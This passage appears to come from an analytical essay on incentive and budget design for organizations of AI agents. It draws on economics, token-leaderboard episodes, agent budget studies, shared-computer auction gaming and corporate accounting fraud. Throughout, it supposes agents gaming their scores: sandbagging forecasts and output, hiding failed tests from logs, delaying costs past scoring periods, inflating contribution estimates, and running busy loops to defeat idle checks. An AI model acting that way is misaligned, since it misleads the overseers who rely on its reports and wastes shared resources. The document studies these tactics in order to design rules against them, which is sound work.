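| Coding | 120 | 90 |
| Testing | 40 | 20 |
| Research | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 120 |

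The Shapley shares add up to the value of the release, which matters when headquarters has a fixed sum to pay out. The difference rewards add up to more, which is harmless if they serve only as scores. Difference rewards also give better incentives here. If the testing agent could spend 7 credits to raise its contribution from 40 to 50, its difference reward would rise by 10, but its Shapley share would rise by only 5. Under Shapley shares, the agent wouldn't make the improvement, which is another example of the hold-up problem.

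Both methods depend on hypothetical results, which agents may be able to influence. A testing agent can raise its difference reward by keeping its notes in a form nobody else can use, because the project would then do worse without it. Two interchangeable testing agents each get a difference reward of zero, although removing both would lose the project 40 credits. Shapley shares can reward an agent for splitting its work. If the testing agent divides its work between two helpers and makes both essential, the 40 credits that testing adds are shared three ways instead of two, and the helpers together get 26.67 credits instead of the 20 that the single agent would get.

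Headquarters can measure the missing results by rerunning the project without some of the agents. With ten agents, difference rewards take ten extra runs, while exact Shapley shares require results for all 1,024 possible groups, including the empty one. In practice, someone has to estimate most of these results.

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agents estimate their contributions themselves. In a simple example, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever that lets another go through a door and collect 10. Neither gains anything without the other, so each agent's Shapley share is half of the net 9 points, or 4.5, and the second agent should pay the first 5.5. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and offers or requests a payment. Afterwards, each estimates its own contribution from the record of the task and negotiates over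 the reward. Hua and colleagues report better cooperation in two games and a simulated software project.

The paper's formula for the final estimate gives the difference reward rather than a true Shapley share, because it uses the agent's contribution to the full group in every term and the weights add up to 1. In the lever example, both agents would estimate their contribution at 9 points, with only 9 to divide between them. They would have to negotiate the split, and an agent that argues well for an inflated estimate may gain from it. The method may suit agents with different owners, but within one organization it would be safer for headquarters to make the estimates.

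### Targets that rise with success

Headquarters often scores a subunit against a target. If good results raise the next target, the subunit has a reason to hold back, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Suppose the testing agent gains 1 credit for each useful run above its target and loses 1 for each run below it, and each week's target is the previous week's output. If the first target is 100, its total bonus over ten weeks is

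(y₁ − 100) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y₁₀ − y₉) = y₁₀ − 100

where y₁ to y₁₀ are the weekly outputs. An agent that makes 120 runs every week earns 20 credits in total. So does an agent that makes 100 runs for nine weeks and 120 in the tenth. If runs cost the agent anything, the second does better.

Dropping the penalty for missing the target makes things worse. An agent that alternates between 80 and 120 runs a week would then earn 40 credits every second week, while one that always completes 120 would earn 20 in the first week and nothing afterward. Even if no agent planned this, headquarters could end up with the version of the testing agent whose output swings most by keeping whichever version had earned the most bonuses.

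If a target is fixed, or based on what other subunits achieve, an agent's success does not affect its own next target. Targets based on other subunits' results are less reliable when the subunits are copies of one model, because all the copies may hold back.

Economist Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that companies reward false forecasts when they base bonuses on budget targets. Suppose the testing agent expects to complete 100 runs but could complete anywhere from 80 to 120, and it gets 50 credits for reaching a target based on its own forecast. It should forecast 80, which guarantees the bonus. Headquarters then plans the release around a number that the agent expects to beat. Jensen proposed paying for results at a constant rate, regardless of the target. The agent then gains nothing from a low forecast, but it also has no particular reason to make a careful one.

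### Paying for an accurate forecast

In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), Weitzman analyzed a bonus formula from Soviet planning that rewards both output and honest forecasting. In one version, the testing agent gets 2 credits for each run it forecasts and 1 more for each run above the forecast, and loses 3 for each run below it.

If the agent will make 100 runs and forecasts 100, it earns 200 credits. If it forecasts 80, it earns 160 plus a bonus of 20 for the extra runs, or 180. If it forecasts 120, it earns 240 minus a penalty of 60 for the missing runs, also 180. Once the forecast is set, the agent still gains from making more runs, because each one either adds 1 credit or avoids a loss of 3. An accurate forecast earns the most whenever the rate for forecast runs is between the bonus for extra runs and the penalty for missing ones.

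When output is uncertain, the rates determine which forecast is best for the agent. With rates of 2, 1 and 3, the agent should forecast a number that it is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the penalty were 5 instead of 3, it should forecast a lower number, one that it has only a one-in-four chance of missing. Headquarters could choose the higher penalty if a shortfall would delay a release.

The scheme fails once the forecast has other consequences for the agent. Suppose headquarters gives more accelerator hours to agents with higher forecasts, and those hours add 1.5 credits to the agent's score for each run it forecasts. Or suppose a higher forecast leads to harder targets later, which lower its score by 1.5 credits per forecast run. The table shows the total score in each case when true output is 100.

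| Forecast | Bonus alone | With extra resources | With harder later targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 180 | 300 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 350 | 50 |
| 120 | 180 | 360 | 0 |

An agent loses only 1 credit per run for a false forecast, whether too high or too low, so it profits from lying whenever the lie gains it more than that elsewhere. Rates of 5, 1 and 9 would raise the loss to 4 credits per run, but would also quadruple the penalty for honest mistakes. It is better to keep the forecast out of resource decisions and later targets, although this is a real sacrifice because headquarters usually wants forecasts for those decisions.

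### Ranking people by tokens used

In 2025 and 2026, some large companies gave employees a reason to use more AI whether or not it helped their work. Spending tokens improved an employee's standing, so w was negative in the equation at the start of this section. People were directing the AI tools, so the episode is evidence about human behavior.

Meta told employees in November 2025 that results achieved with AI would be a core expectation for the following year, according to 卜's *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information. An internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics ranked the top 250 users by tokens. Some employees had AI agents run several tasks at once to raise their counts, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens over one 30-day period, and the figure later rose to 73.7 trillion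 before the leaderboard was taken down. Useful work with AI may also have been growing, so the 22% increase doesn't show how much of the usage was waste.

At Amazon, a ranking called Kirorank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes badges that employees could earn for usage. These rewards were mostly status, but they were enough to get some employees to waste computing time. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon shut Kirorank down on May 29, 2026, and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a test version that only some employees used.

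Cost pressure led some companies to cap AI use. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would limit their token use, and it built a dashboard to track spending and flag unusual peaks. It plans more structured token budgets for 2027. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Uber and Walmart among the other companies that set caps.

The companies also changed what they measured. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that Meta told engineers in September that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". A spokesperson called this a clarification and said that Meta had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees disagreed. Amazon adopted "normalized deployments", a measure of whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. It also set a target of more than 80% of developers using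 AI each week, so it still measures use as well as results.

Amazon hasn't abandoned token counts entirely. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls such measures deeply flawed and warns against turning them into targets, but finds that they correlate well with the output that matters. That correlation could weaken if people start using tokens just to raise the count. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the memo suggests that managers check whether the heaviest users are actually delivering more.

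These accounts are based on company statements and on what employees told reporters. They show that token rankings can lead employees to inflate their use, but none gives the share of employees who did so.

### Do AI agents respond to budgets?

People responded to token counts even when the reward was a badge, but current AI agents may barely respond to a budget that headquarters states in the prompt.

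*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the effect of limiting a coding agent's tokens from the effect of telling it about the limit. In the main test, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a mid-sized open model, tried to repair 136 short Python functions, with four runs per function in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Some agents got no message about the cap, some got a sentence stating the budget, and some got a placebo sentence of similar length that said only that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations.

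| Condition | Functions repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. Stating the budget seemed to help more than saying nothing, but the neutral sentence helped at least as much (difference −2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown after each turn, a request to plan and a warning about the consequences didn't do noticeably better. When nobody enforced the stated budget of 1,532 tokens, agents used about six times that amount on average.

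The task left little room for economizing, because the agent submitted a complete program at every turn. The agents' training also hadn't rewarded them for staying within budget. Nabi and colleagues note that frontier models might behave differently on larger jobs.

Stronger models also have trouble with budgets. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks with a stated budget and a price for each action. A local search cost 18 units, a web search 70 and an in-depth research tool 260. Agents based on Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct, properly researched answers within budget on only 3.9–24.0% of the tasks. Where a cheap search was enough, Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of tasks and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and never used the research tool on the 115 questions that required it. On one of these, it had a budget of 480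 and gave up after spending 228, although a local search followed by the research tool would have found the answer for 322.

Wu and colleagues then varied GPT-5.4's budget from too small for the expensive route to more than enough. The share of tasks on which it took that route rose only from 0% to 3%. An internal market can't direct resources well if the buyer makes nearly the same choices whatever its budget.

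Part of the difficulty may be that agents can't predict their own needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without a budget limit in four settings. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that failed, the models still tended to think success was possible after using 60% of the budget.

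These forecasts aren't gaming, since asking for too little leaves an agent short, but they complicate the design of rewards. A subunit that wants more hours will overstate its needs, while an honest agent with this bias will understate them, so headquarters can't tell from an overrun alone whether an agent lied. Weitzman's formula would penalize the honest agent for an error it may not be able to correct. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to give ranges for its remaining costs, but only 47% of the ranges contained the true figure.

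The models' warnings were still useful when they came. Stopping a run once the model declared its task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. For now, headquarters should enforce budgets from outside the agent and base its forecasts on records of past runs. Before it relies on a price, it can test whether price affects how much an agent buys by giving copies of the agent the same tasks at 1, 3 and 6 credits an hour.

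## How users of shared computers gamed allocation systems

Users of shared computers have exploited even small flaws in the rules for sharing them. The best-documented case is Mirage, an auction for time on a network of wireless sensors at Intel's research lab in Berkeley. Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues describe its first four months in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (2005). They knew their auction wasn't strategyproof and wanted to see how users would try to game it.

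### How Mirage sold sensor time

Mirage allocated time on a network of 148 sensor nodes on the lab's ceiling, 97 of one type and 51 of another. Researchers from universities and companies used the network for free to test their programs. Eighteen projects registered, and 11 of them bid and received time. Between December 9, 2004 and April 8, 2005, Mirage received 322 bids and allocated 312,148 node hours.

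A user could, for example, request any 32 nodes of one type for eight hours at any time in the next two days, and state the most they would pay in credits, a virtual currency. Users could request blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hours. Every hour, a program ranked the bids by credits per node hour, then went down the list and accepted each bid that still fitted into the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid.

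Most accounts started with a baseline of 1,000 credits, and two internal users' accounts started with 2,000. After each auction, a central bank divided the winners' payments among all accounts according to fixed shares, so users who stayed away at busy times gained credits from those who bought. To keep idle users from holding large balances, the bank also taxed savings above the baseline at 5% every four hours and redistributed the proceeds. At that rate, half of any excess disappears in a little over two days, so saving for a deadline two weeks away was nearly pointless. The team didn't collect the data needed to judge whether another rate would have worked better (Ng, 2011, *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*).

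Bids per node hour varied by more than four orders of magnitude, and prices rose exponentially before two conference deadlines. This is a good argument for an auction, because under an equal split an urgent experiment gets no more node hours than a trivial one. But some of the variation probably came from users who bid less than the nodes were worth to them.

### Four ways to bid

At first, everyone could see all outstanding bids. When demand looked weak, some users bid very little, and one often bid 1 or 2 credits when nobody else was bidding.

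Most users bid once and logged out, and some revised their bid only once. Only a few stayed online long enough to narrowly outbid the others at the last minute. Someone who valued a block of nodes at 500 credits and bid 2 could therefore lose it to someone who valued it at 50 and bid 3. Failing to revise a bid isn't gaming, but if users had raised their bids whenever a rival appeared, the user who valued the nodes most would eventually have won, and low bids would have done little harm.

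The third strategy was to ask for shorter blocks. Before a deadline, users booked the whole 72-hour window, and from then on only one new hour opened up every hour. A user who wanted 32 consecutive hours had to wait 32 hours for them to open up, whatever they bid, so someone who asked for 16 could take the nodes first. Others responded by asking for even shorter blocks, until winning bids were down to 2 hours. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) reports that at the busiest times no bid for a longer block could succeed. Anyone with a long experiment had to keep bidding for short blocks, with no guarantee of getting consecutive ones.

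The team changed the rules on March 29, 2005. It hid outstanding bids, which greatly reduced the first two behaviors. It also extended the window to 104 hours but still required every booking to start within the first 72. Whenever a node became free at a new starting time, it was now also free for the next 32 hours, so the longest block fit as easily as the shortest and users could no longer get ahead of others by asking for less time.

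This repair did not change the ranking rule, which a user exploited four days later. User U2 had bid for all 97 nodes of one type for 32 hours. User U1 wanted the same 97 nodes for four hours and split the request into three bids.

| Bidder | Credits | Nodes | Hours | Credits per node hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 0.512 |
| U1 | 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.813 |
| U1 | 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.052 |
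| U1 | 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.008 |

U1's bid of 130 credits ranked first and took 40 nodes. That left 57 nodes in those hours, too few for U2's bid. U1 could tell from past winning bids that other users were also asking for all 97 nodes, because they needed to run large experiments before the deadline. Nobody else could use the remaining 57, so U1's two small bids, for 24 and 33 nodes, took them all.

U1 paid 136 credits in total, or 0.35 per node hour. A single bid of 136 for all 97 nodes would have lost to U2's bid of 0.512 per node hour. U1 would have had to bid about 199 credits to win, so splitting the request saved at least 63.

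Ng and colleagues proposed several remedies. One was to allow each user only one outstanding bid. Another was to consider a user's overlapping bids from lowest to highest, so that U1's bid of 1 credit would have come first and lost to U2. A third was to search for the combination of bids with the highest total value, which takes much more computation. The first two remedies work only if the operator knows which bids are for the same user, and U1 could have hidden this by asking a colleague with another account to submit the small bids.

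Even if each hourly auction is strategyproof, users can still have a reason to wait for a later one with less competition, much as Google's teams profited from price differences between auctions. Ng later designed an allocator that prevents users from gaining by misreporting values or sizes, but they can still gain a limited amount by misreporting the times at which they need resources.

Mirage had few users, and most of them knew one another. Once some gained an edge, many others adopted their own strategies. Nobody measured how much value the gaming destroyed, and 11 projects are too few to estimate how common gaming would be elsewhere. But short blocks had an advantage because of the arithmetic of the rules, so AI agents could exploit it too.

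What users stood to gain also mattered. Some of the same researchers ran a second auction, Bellagio, on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network of more than 800 machines. Bellagio sold extra processor time to users who already had a free share, and it received only 23 bids before it closed in the summer of 2005. AuYoung and colleagues report no gaming there. Mirage's auction, in contrast, was the only way to get a sensor node. Some users also disliked waiting for an auction to find out whether they would get anything, so AuYoung, Chun and colleagues developed an option to buy resources immediately at a higher price (*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, 2007).

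### Busy loops and false labels

Users have also gamed systems that don't use bids. Ghodsi and colleagues' conference slides on dominant resource fairness mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a certain share of the time, such as 80%. Some users met the threshold by running busy loops, code that keeps a processor working without producing anything. The employees who gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb a token leaderboard did much the same thing.

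The other case involved a cloud provider that set separate quotas for *map* tasks, which each process one piece of a large dataset, and *reduce* tasks, which combine the results. When some users discovered that the map quota was low, they wrote map work to run in slots meant for reduce tasks. The slides don't name either company or give the number of users, so they show only that people have used these tricks.

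Ghodsi and colleagues also show how a user could exploit a scheduler that tries to keep as much of a cluster busy as possible. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two users run tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 GB. The memory runs out after 50 tasks, which leaves half the processors idle. If one user claims that its tasks need 2 processors each, 50 of them would appear to fill the cluster. The scheduler then favors that user and may run 50 of its tasks and none of the other user's, although half the processors remain idle.

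### Overstated needs

Dominant resource fairness is meant to keep users from gaining by overstating what their tasks need, but this can fail when a scheduler has to place whole tasks. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) gives an example of two users with identical tasks and a cluster with room for four of them. If both users are honest, each runs two tasks. If user B claims that its tasks are three times their true size, the scheduler places one task for each user, which fills the cluster, and B can then run three real tasks in its space.

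If the scheduler could place fractions of tasks, both users would get half the cluster and B would gain nothing. Limiting request sizes also helps. In a cluster with room for 400 tasks, a user who triples the size of each request ends up with room for 201 instead of 200. But Metin points out that a limit would also exclude genuinely large jobs.

*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) argues that users under a different sharing rule can hardly profit from lying, because they don't know how many other jobs are active. In one example from its model, a job needs 0.1 units of a second resource for each task, and its competitors rely mainly on that resource. The job does best to claim about 0.53 units when it has one competitor and about 0.18 when it has five, but to tell the truth when it has ten. When the number of competitors kept changing, no false claim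 that stayed the same was profitable among those the researchers tested.

This protection depends on how much users can find out. U1 didn't need to know exactly how many rivals it had, because past results showed what they were requesting. AI agents that can read a shared queue would have even more information.

Verma and colleagues report that some users of Google's Borg bought spare quota and also overstated what individual tasks would use. Borg normally killed a task that used more memory than it had requested and slowed down one that used too much processor time, so a generous request protected the task. In early versions, tasks on the same machine could also slow each other down, so some users inflated their requests to leave less room for other tasks. In extreme cases, users asked for machines of their own.

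Some users instead requested very little processor time for their batch jobs, so that Borg could place the jobs easily and they could try to use whatever capacity was idle. About 20% of lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor core, although some may have needed no more.

Google reduced the damage from inflated requests without identifying who was exaggerating. After a task had run for five minutes, Borg slowly lowered the resources it reserved for the task toward measured use plus a safety margin. It lent the rest to jobs that could tolerate interruptions, and about 20% of the work in a typical cluster ran on this reclaimed capacity. Google also improved the separation between tasks, which weakened users' motive for keeping other tasks off their machines.

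The safety margin kept Borg from reclaiming all the resources that tasks reserved but did not use. When Google reduced the margin for a week in one cluster, tasks ran out of memory slightly more often. Google later adopted an intermediate setting in other clusters.

### Idle accelerators

Records from AI clusters also show large gaps between the computing resources people reserve and what they use. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined interactive sessions in which users kept graphics processors (GPUs) reserved. The reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them went unused for the whole session. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), jobs that needed several GPUs had a median wait of two days, although the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity over the ten days studied.

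Hoarding could explain these gaps, but so could people pausing to read their results or programs waiting for data. The rules can also cause idleness. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster with 219 GPUs and fixed monthly quotas, where average use was 19.8% in the week studied. Groups used up their quotas in bursts, and their allocations then sat idle until the next busy period.

Headquarters might respond by taking back any accelerator that looks idle, but a simple threshold would again encourage busy loops. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a machine as idle if its GPU use, measured once a minute, stays below 5% for 30 minutes. If headquarters used this rule to reclaim machines, a program could keep one by making its GPU work for a minute or two every half hour.

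It would be safer to charge for every reserved hour, whether or not the agent uses it. The agent then gains nothing by running a busy loop, and it has a reason to return hours it doesn't need if it values the credits.

### Rules and traces

The table sorts these behaviors by what the user did. Few of the accounts explain how operators caught anyone, so most of the traces are inferred from how each trick works.

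| Type | Reported case | Rule that invited it | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated need | Borg tasks requested more than they would use | Borg killed or slowed tasks that exceeded their requests | Requests far above the highest measured use |
| Hoarding | Google teams bought spare quota | Teams bought quota months ahead and feared later shortages | Quota stays unused while others wait |
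| Faked use | Users ran busy loops | Only users above a utilization threshold got dedicated machines | Steady processor activity, often just above the threshold, with little output |
| Relabeled work | Users ran map work in reduce slots | Each label had its own quota, and nobody checked the labels | Tasks that read and write data in ways that don't match their label |
| Timing | Mirage users asked for shorter blocks | Short blocks fitted before long ones, whatever the bids | One user books many short blocks for the same job |
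| Splitting | U1 divided one request into three bids | The program ranked each bid separately | Overlapping bids at very different rates that add up to the whole pool |
| Pooling of accounts | Google Brain researchers used absent colleagues' credits | Each person had a separate budget | One person's jobs appear on several accounts |
| Understated value or need | Mirage users bid 1 or 2 credits, and Borg batch jobs requested little processor time | Winners paid their own bids, and small requests were easier to place | Bids that follow rivals' bids, or use far above the request |

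Each of these traces can have an innocent explanation. A request far above normal use may be for a rare peak in traffic, and a user may book several short blocks because the job has several short stages. Pooling may be part of the design, as in Mirage, where members of a project shared one account, and Bellagio, where everyone at a site shared one.

### Telling harmless behavior from harmful

Some of these behaviors harmed nobody. AuYoung and colleagues say that underbidding isn't necessarily a problem when supply exceeds demand, since everyone who wants nodes gets them. A bid of 1 credit may be close to the right price, because the shadow price of an idle node is zero. Borg's batch jobs did useful work with processor time that would otherwise have been wasted, although their low requests made it harder to plan how many tasks a machine could hold.

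Headquarters can test a suspicious request by replacing it with an honest version and rerunning the allocation with everyone else's requests unchanged. The honest version of an inflated request is the measured use plus a reasonable margin. Split bids become a single bid for the same total, and a chain of short bookings becomes one booking for the whole job. Headquarters usually doesn't know the true value behind a low bid, so it can try a range of higher bids. If no one else's allocation changes, the behavior did no direct harm in that round.

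By this test, a bid of 2 credits with no rivals is harmless, because any higher bid would have had the same result. U1's split bid is not harmless because it did change the result: a single bid of 136 credits would have lost to U2. Whether the organization lost anything depends on how much the time was worth to U1. If four hours on all 97 nodes were worth 300 credits to U1, an honest bid could also have won, and splitting mainly lowered the price. If they were worth only 150, U1 got time that should have gone to U2.

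Google already has a simulator that could run such tests. It contains the real scheduling code and can replay saved states of Borg's scheduler. Verma and colleagues describe using it to find faults and plan capacity, but not to look for gaming.

A replay covers only one round, though, and some of the damage comes later. Google's quota sales are closely tied to its decisions about how many machines it needs, so spare quota that displaces nobody this month could still lead the company to buy too many. Headquarters can replay one altered request with some confidence, but it can't use a replay to see how a different rule would have worked, because users would have made different requests. To compare two rules, it has to try both. This is why AuYoung and colleagues couldn't use Mirage's records to calculate how much better or worse a simple queue would have done.

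## How business units manipulated internal accounts

Users of shared computers mostly gamed the rules that decided who got the machines. A subunit can also raise its score without getting more resources, by changing how the accounts record its costs and results. Companies have long experience of this because they have judged divisions on each division's own profits for decades. The examples with AI agents apply the same arithmetic, but all the evidence in this section comes from people, so it is an inference that agents would behave the same way.

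### Moving results between periods

Many bonus plans have a floor, below which a manager gets no bonus, and a cap, above which further profit adds nothing. Suppose headquarters gives the testing agent 1 point for each credit of monthly profit between 100 and 200. If the agent earns 80 credits in the first month and 150 in the second, it should get 50 points. If it delays recording 50 credits of income until the second month, its profits become 30 and 200, and it gets 100 points. An agent that earns 250 credits and then 150 can also gain 50 points by delaying 50 credits, because profit above the cap earns no points. In both cases, total profit over the two months stays the same.

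An agent within the range has the opposite incentive, to record income early, if it expects to miss the floor or exceed the cap next month.

Guidry, Leone and Rock (1999), in *Earnings-based bonus plans and earnings management by business-unit managers*, tested these predictions on the business units of one large conglomerate and found results consistent with them. Managers whose profits fell below the floor or above the cap were more likely than managers in between to make accounting choices that lowered income. Business units are a good place to study this behavior because the annual bonus matters more to a unit manager than to a chief executive with a lot of company stock.

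The study is systematic, but it covers only one company, and a unit having a terrible year may simply have more real losses to record. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* also objects that much of the research on bonuses, including this study, relies on very good and very bad results. There, managers' and shareholders' interests are closely aligned, which makes self-serving choices hard to detect.

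The television business of Toshiba, a Japanese electronics company, moved costs between quarters more directly. In *役員責任調査委員会の調査報告書公表についてのお知らせ* (2015), three outside lawyers examined whether Toshiba's executives were legally liable for false accounts. They found that the business had asked suppliers of services such as advertising to send their invoices a quarter late. It had also negotiated immediate discounts from parts suppliers on the understanding that it would pay higher prices later.

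An AI agent could do something similar if its scoring period ends every Sunday night. It could start an expensive helper late on Sunday so that most of the bill arrives on Monday, or leave a failed test out of the log until the next week. An agent that exists for only one scoring period has even more reason to postpone costs, because they will never count against it. But it gains nothing from saving income for later, so headquarters should expect its errors to overstate its performance rather than understate it.

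### Moving profit between accounts

A subunit can also improve its accounts at another subunit's expense. If the coding agent buys 100 test runs at 20 credits each and somebody raises the price to 25 after the work is done, 500 credits of profit move to the testing agent. A false cost report made in advance would have reduced the number of runs, but a later price change doesn't. The organization's total result therefore stays the same, and anyone who checks only the total will find nothing wrong. The harm comes later, if headquarters expands the testing agent because it looks so profitable.

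A recent case at Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, involved internal prices. ADM had promoted its Nutrition segment to investors as an important source of growth. In January 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* concluded that fraud had materially inflated the segment's performance. *More than 30 years after fraud at Archer Daniels Midland* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the internal sales behind the inflated results were not at market prices. According to DTN's *ADM Pays $40 Million in SEC Settlement* (2026), the company overstated Nutrition's annual operating profit by 9.2%.

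The SEC alleges that Vikram Luthar, who was Nutrition's finance chief before becoming ADM's, manipulated these sales to shift profit from other segments. The case against him was still open in January 2026. If the allegation is correct, the manipulation involved someone at headquarters, whom the other segments would have expected to keep the prices fair. An orchestrating program could create the same problem if its score depended on how well one subunit did.

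At the end of a quarter, Toshiba's television business temporarily raised the prices it charged Toshiba's own sales companies abroad. This increased the parent company's sales and profit, while the foreign companies held stock at inflated values.

A subunit can also gain by shifting shared costs between projects that headquarters funds differently. Suppose the research agent has a fixed budget for one project, while headquarters reimburses all its costs on another. The agent spends 300 credits preparing data that both projects use equally. If it charges 150 credits to each project, 150 come out of its fixed budget. If it charges all 300 to the reimbursed project, its surplus rises by 150 and headquarters pays 150 more for the same work.

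American defense contractors have the same motive when they sell to the government at reimbursed cost and to other customers at market prices. The evidence that they act on it is mixed. Economists have attributed the high profits on government work to shifted overhead, but McGowan and Vendrzyk concluded in 2002 that cost shifting did not explain them. In an AI organization, the risk is greatest where an agent chooses the project label for its own spending. Its tokens may then be charged to the wrong project even if every token is logged correctly.

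### Making more to lower the unit cost

If headquarters scores a unit on cost per item, the unit can improve its score by making items nobody needs. Suppose a data-checking agent has a fixed cost of 1,000 credits a month and spends another 10 on each batch. It sells 50 batches at 35 credits each.

| | Makes 50 batches | Makes 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Cost per batch | 30 | 20 |
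| Batches sold | 50 | 50 |
| Reported profit | 250 | 750 |
| Recorded value of unsold stock | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent's reported profit triples, even though it spent 500 more credits and sold nothing extra, because the accounts spread the fixed cost over all 100 batches and include half of it in the value of unsold stock. Accountants call this method *absorption costing*. That half reduces profit when the agent sells the stock or headquarters writes it off, unless the agent hides it again by producing even more.

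Brüggen, Krishnan and Sedatole (2011), in *Drivers and Consequences of Short-Term Production Decisions*, studied this behavior among car makers. They first interviewed ten managers at one of the three big American manufacturers in late 2006. The company was using 56% of its capacity, and about half of its manufacturing costs were fixed. It charged the cost of idle capacity to the cars it was making, and unit-cost targets affected managers' rewards.

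Production planners started from a forecast of how many cars the company could sell without discounts. If that number was too low to meet the cost target, they looked for new features or price changes that might justify a higher forecast. Then they added a few more cars to fill the factories. When marketing managers objected that they couldn't sell that many, their superiors told them to sell more anyway, because the company would otherwise miss its profit target. One manager said, "basically we talk ourselves into overproduction".

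The managers knew that this was expensive. The company spent $343 million storing vehicles in 2006, and an internal study had found that each car stored for 360 days cost $50 more in warranty repairs than a car sold within 60 days. But these costs appeared elsewhere in the accounts, and the managers expected to have moved to other jobs before a more patient strategy paid off.

Brüggen and colleagues then examined 2,364 monthly observations of 132 car models from 2005 and 2006. For each additional percentage point of excess capacity, production exceeded the forecast made a year earlier by a further 0.495 points. This figure probably overstates the connection because both measures use the same forecast, so a forecast that was too low would make both excess capacity and excess production look large. When the researchers measured excess capacity against the previous year's actual production instead,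 the figure fell to 0.111 but was still statistically significant.

Overproduction was also far from universal. In the median observation, production was 10% below forecast, but in 22% of observations it was more than 20% above forecast. These data can't show that cost accounting caused the overproduction, since a company may also keep factories running to avoid layoffs. The evidence about motives comes from the interviews at one company.

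An agent could overproduce test runs and generated data more easily than a factory could overproduce cars, because files holding a million unneeded training examples are harder to notice than parking lots full of unsold cars. Headquarters can remove the incentive to overproduce by paying the fixed cost from its own budget, as it should for test environments anyway, and scoring the agent only on costs the agent can control.

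### How Toshiba booked profit on parts it would buy back

Toshiba's personal computer business used a more elaborate method, which started with a legitimate arrangement. Toshiba bought the main parts, such as memory and hard disks, sold them to contract manufacturers in Taiwan, and bought back the assembled computers. The manufacturers also worked for Toshiba's competitors, so Toshiba marked up the parts to conceal what it had paid for them. It called the marked-up price a "masking price".

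Toshiba gained nothing from the markup, because the manufacturers added it to the price of the finished computers. But as the auditors 平澤 and 金城 (2015) explain in *東芝不適切会計と部品有償支給*, Toshiba recorded the markup as a reduction in manufacturing costs when it sold the parts, and reversed the reduction only when it bought the finished computers back. Suppose the parts for one computer cost $100 and the masking price is $300. Assembly costs $50, so Toshiba buys the finished computer back for $350 and then sells it to a customer for $170.

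| Event | Toshiba's recorded profit | Correct profit |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter: sells parts to the manufacturer | +$200 | $0 |
| Second quarter: buys back the computer and sells it to a customer | −$180 | +$20 |
| Total | +$20 | +$20 |

Toshiba should have canceled the $200 at the end of the first quarter. It had not really sold the parts, since it was always going to buy them back inside the computers.

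A company that does this once has a problem in the next quarter, when the $200 turns into a loss. Let B be the total markup on parts that have not yet come back. In any quarter,

recorded profit = true profit + (B at the end of the quarter − B at the start)

If B stays the same, the method adds nothing. To report an extra $200 every quarter, the company has to increase B by $200 every quarter. It can do this by raising masking prices or by sending the manufacturers more parts than they need, and Toshiba did both.

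The monthly accounts swung from profit at the end of a quarter to loss in the following month. The business reported a profit of ¥14.9 billion in September 2008 and a loss of ¥14.8 billion in October, then a profit of ¥20.7 billion in December and a loss of ¥19.2 billion in January. The outstanding amount, which managers called "debt" and spoke of "repaying", grew from ¥31.3 billion in June 2009 to ¥81.0 billion in March 2013. It rose by ¥31.4 billion in the last year of that period, and Toshiba later cut its profit for that year by ¥28.1 billion to correct for the parts deals, which is roughly what the formula predicts.

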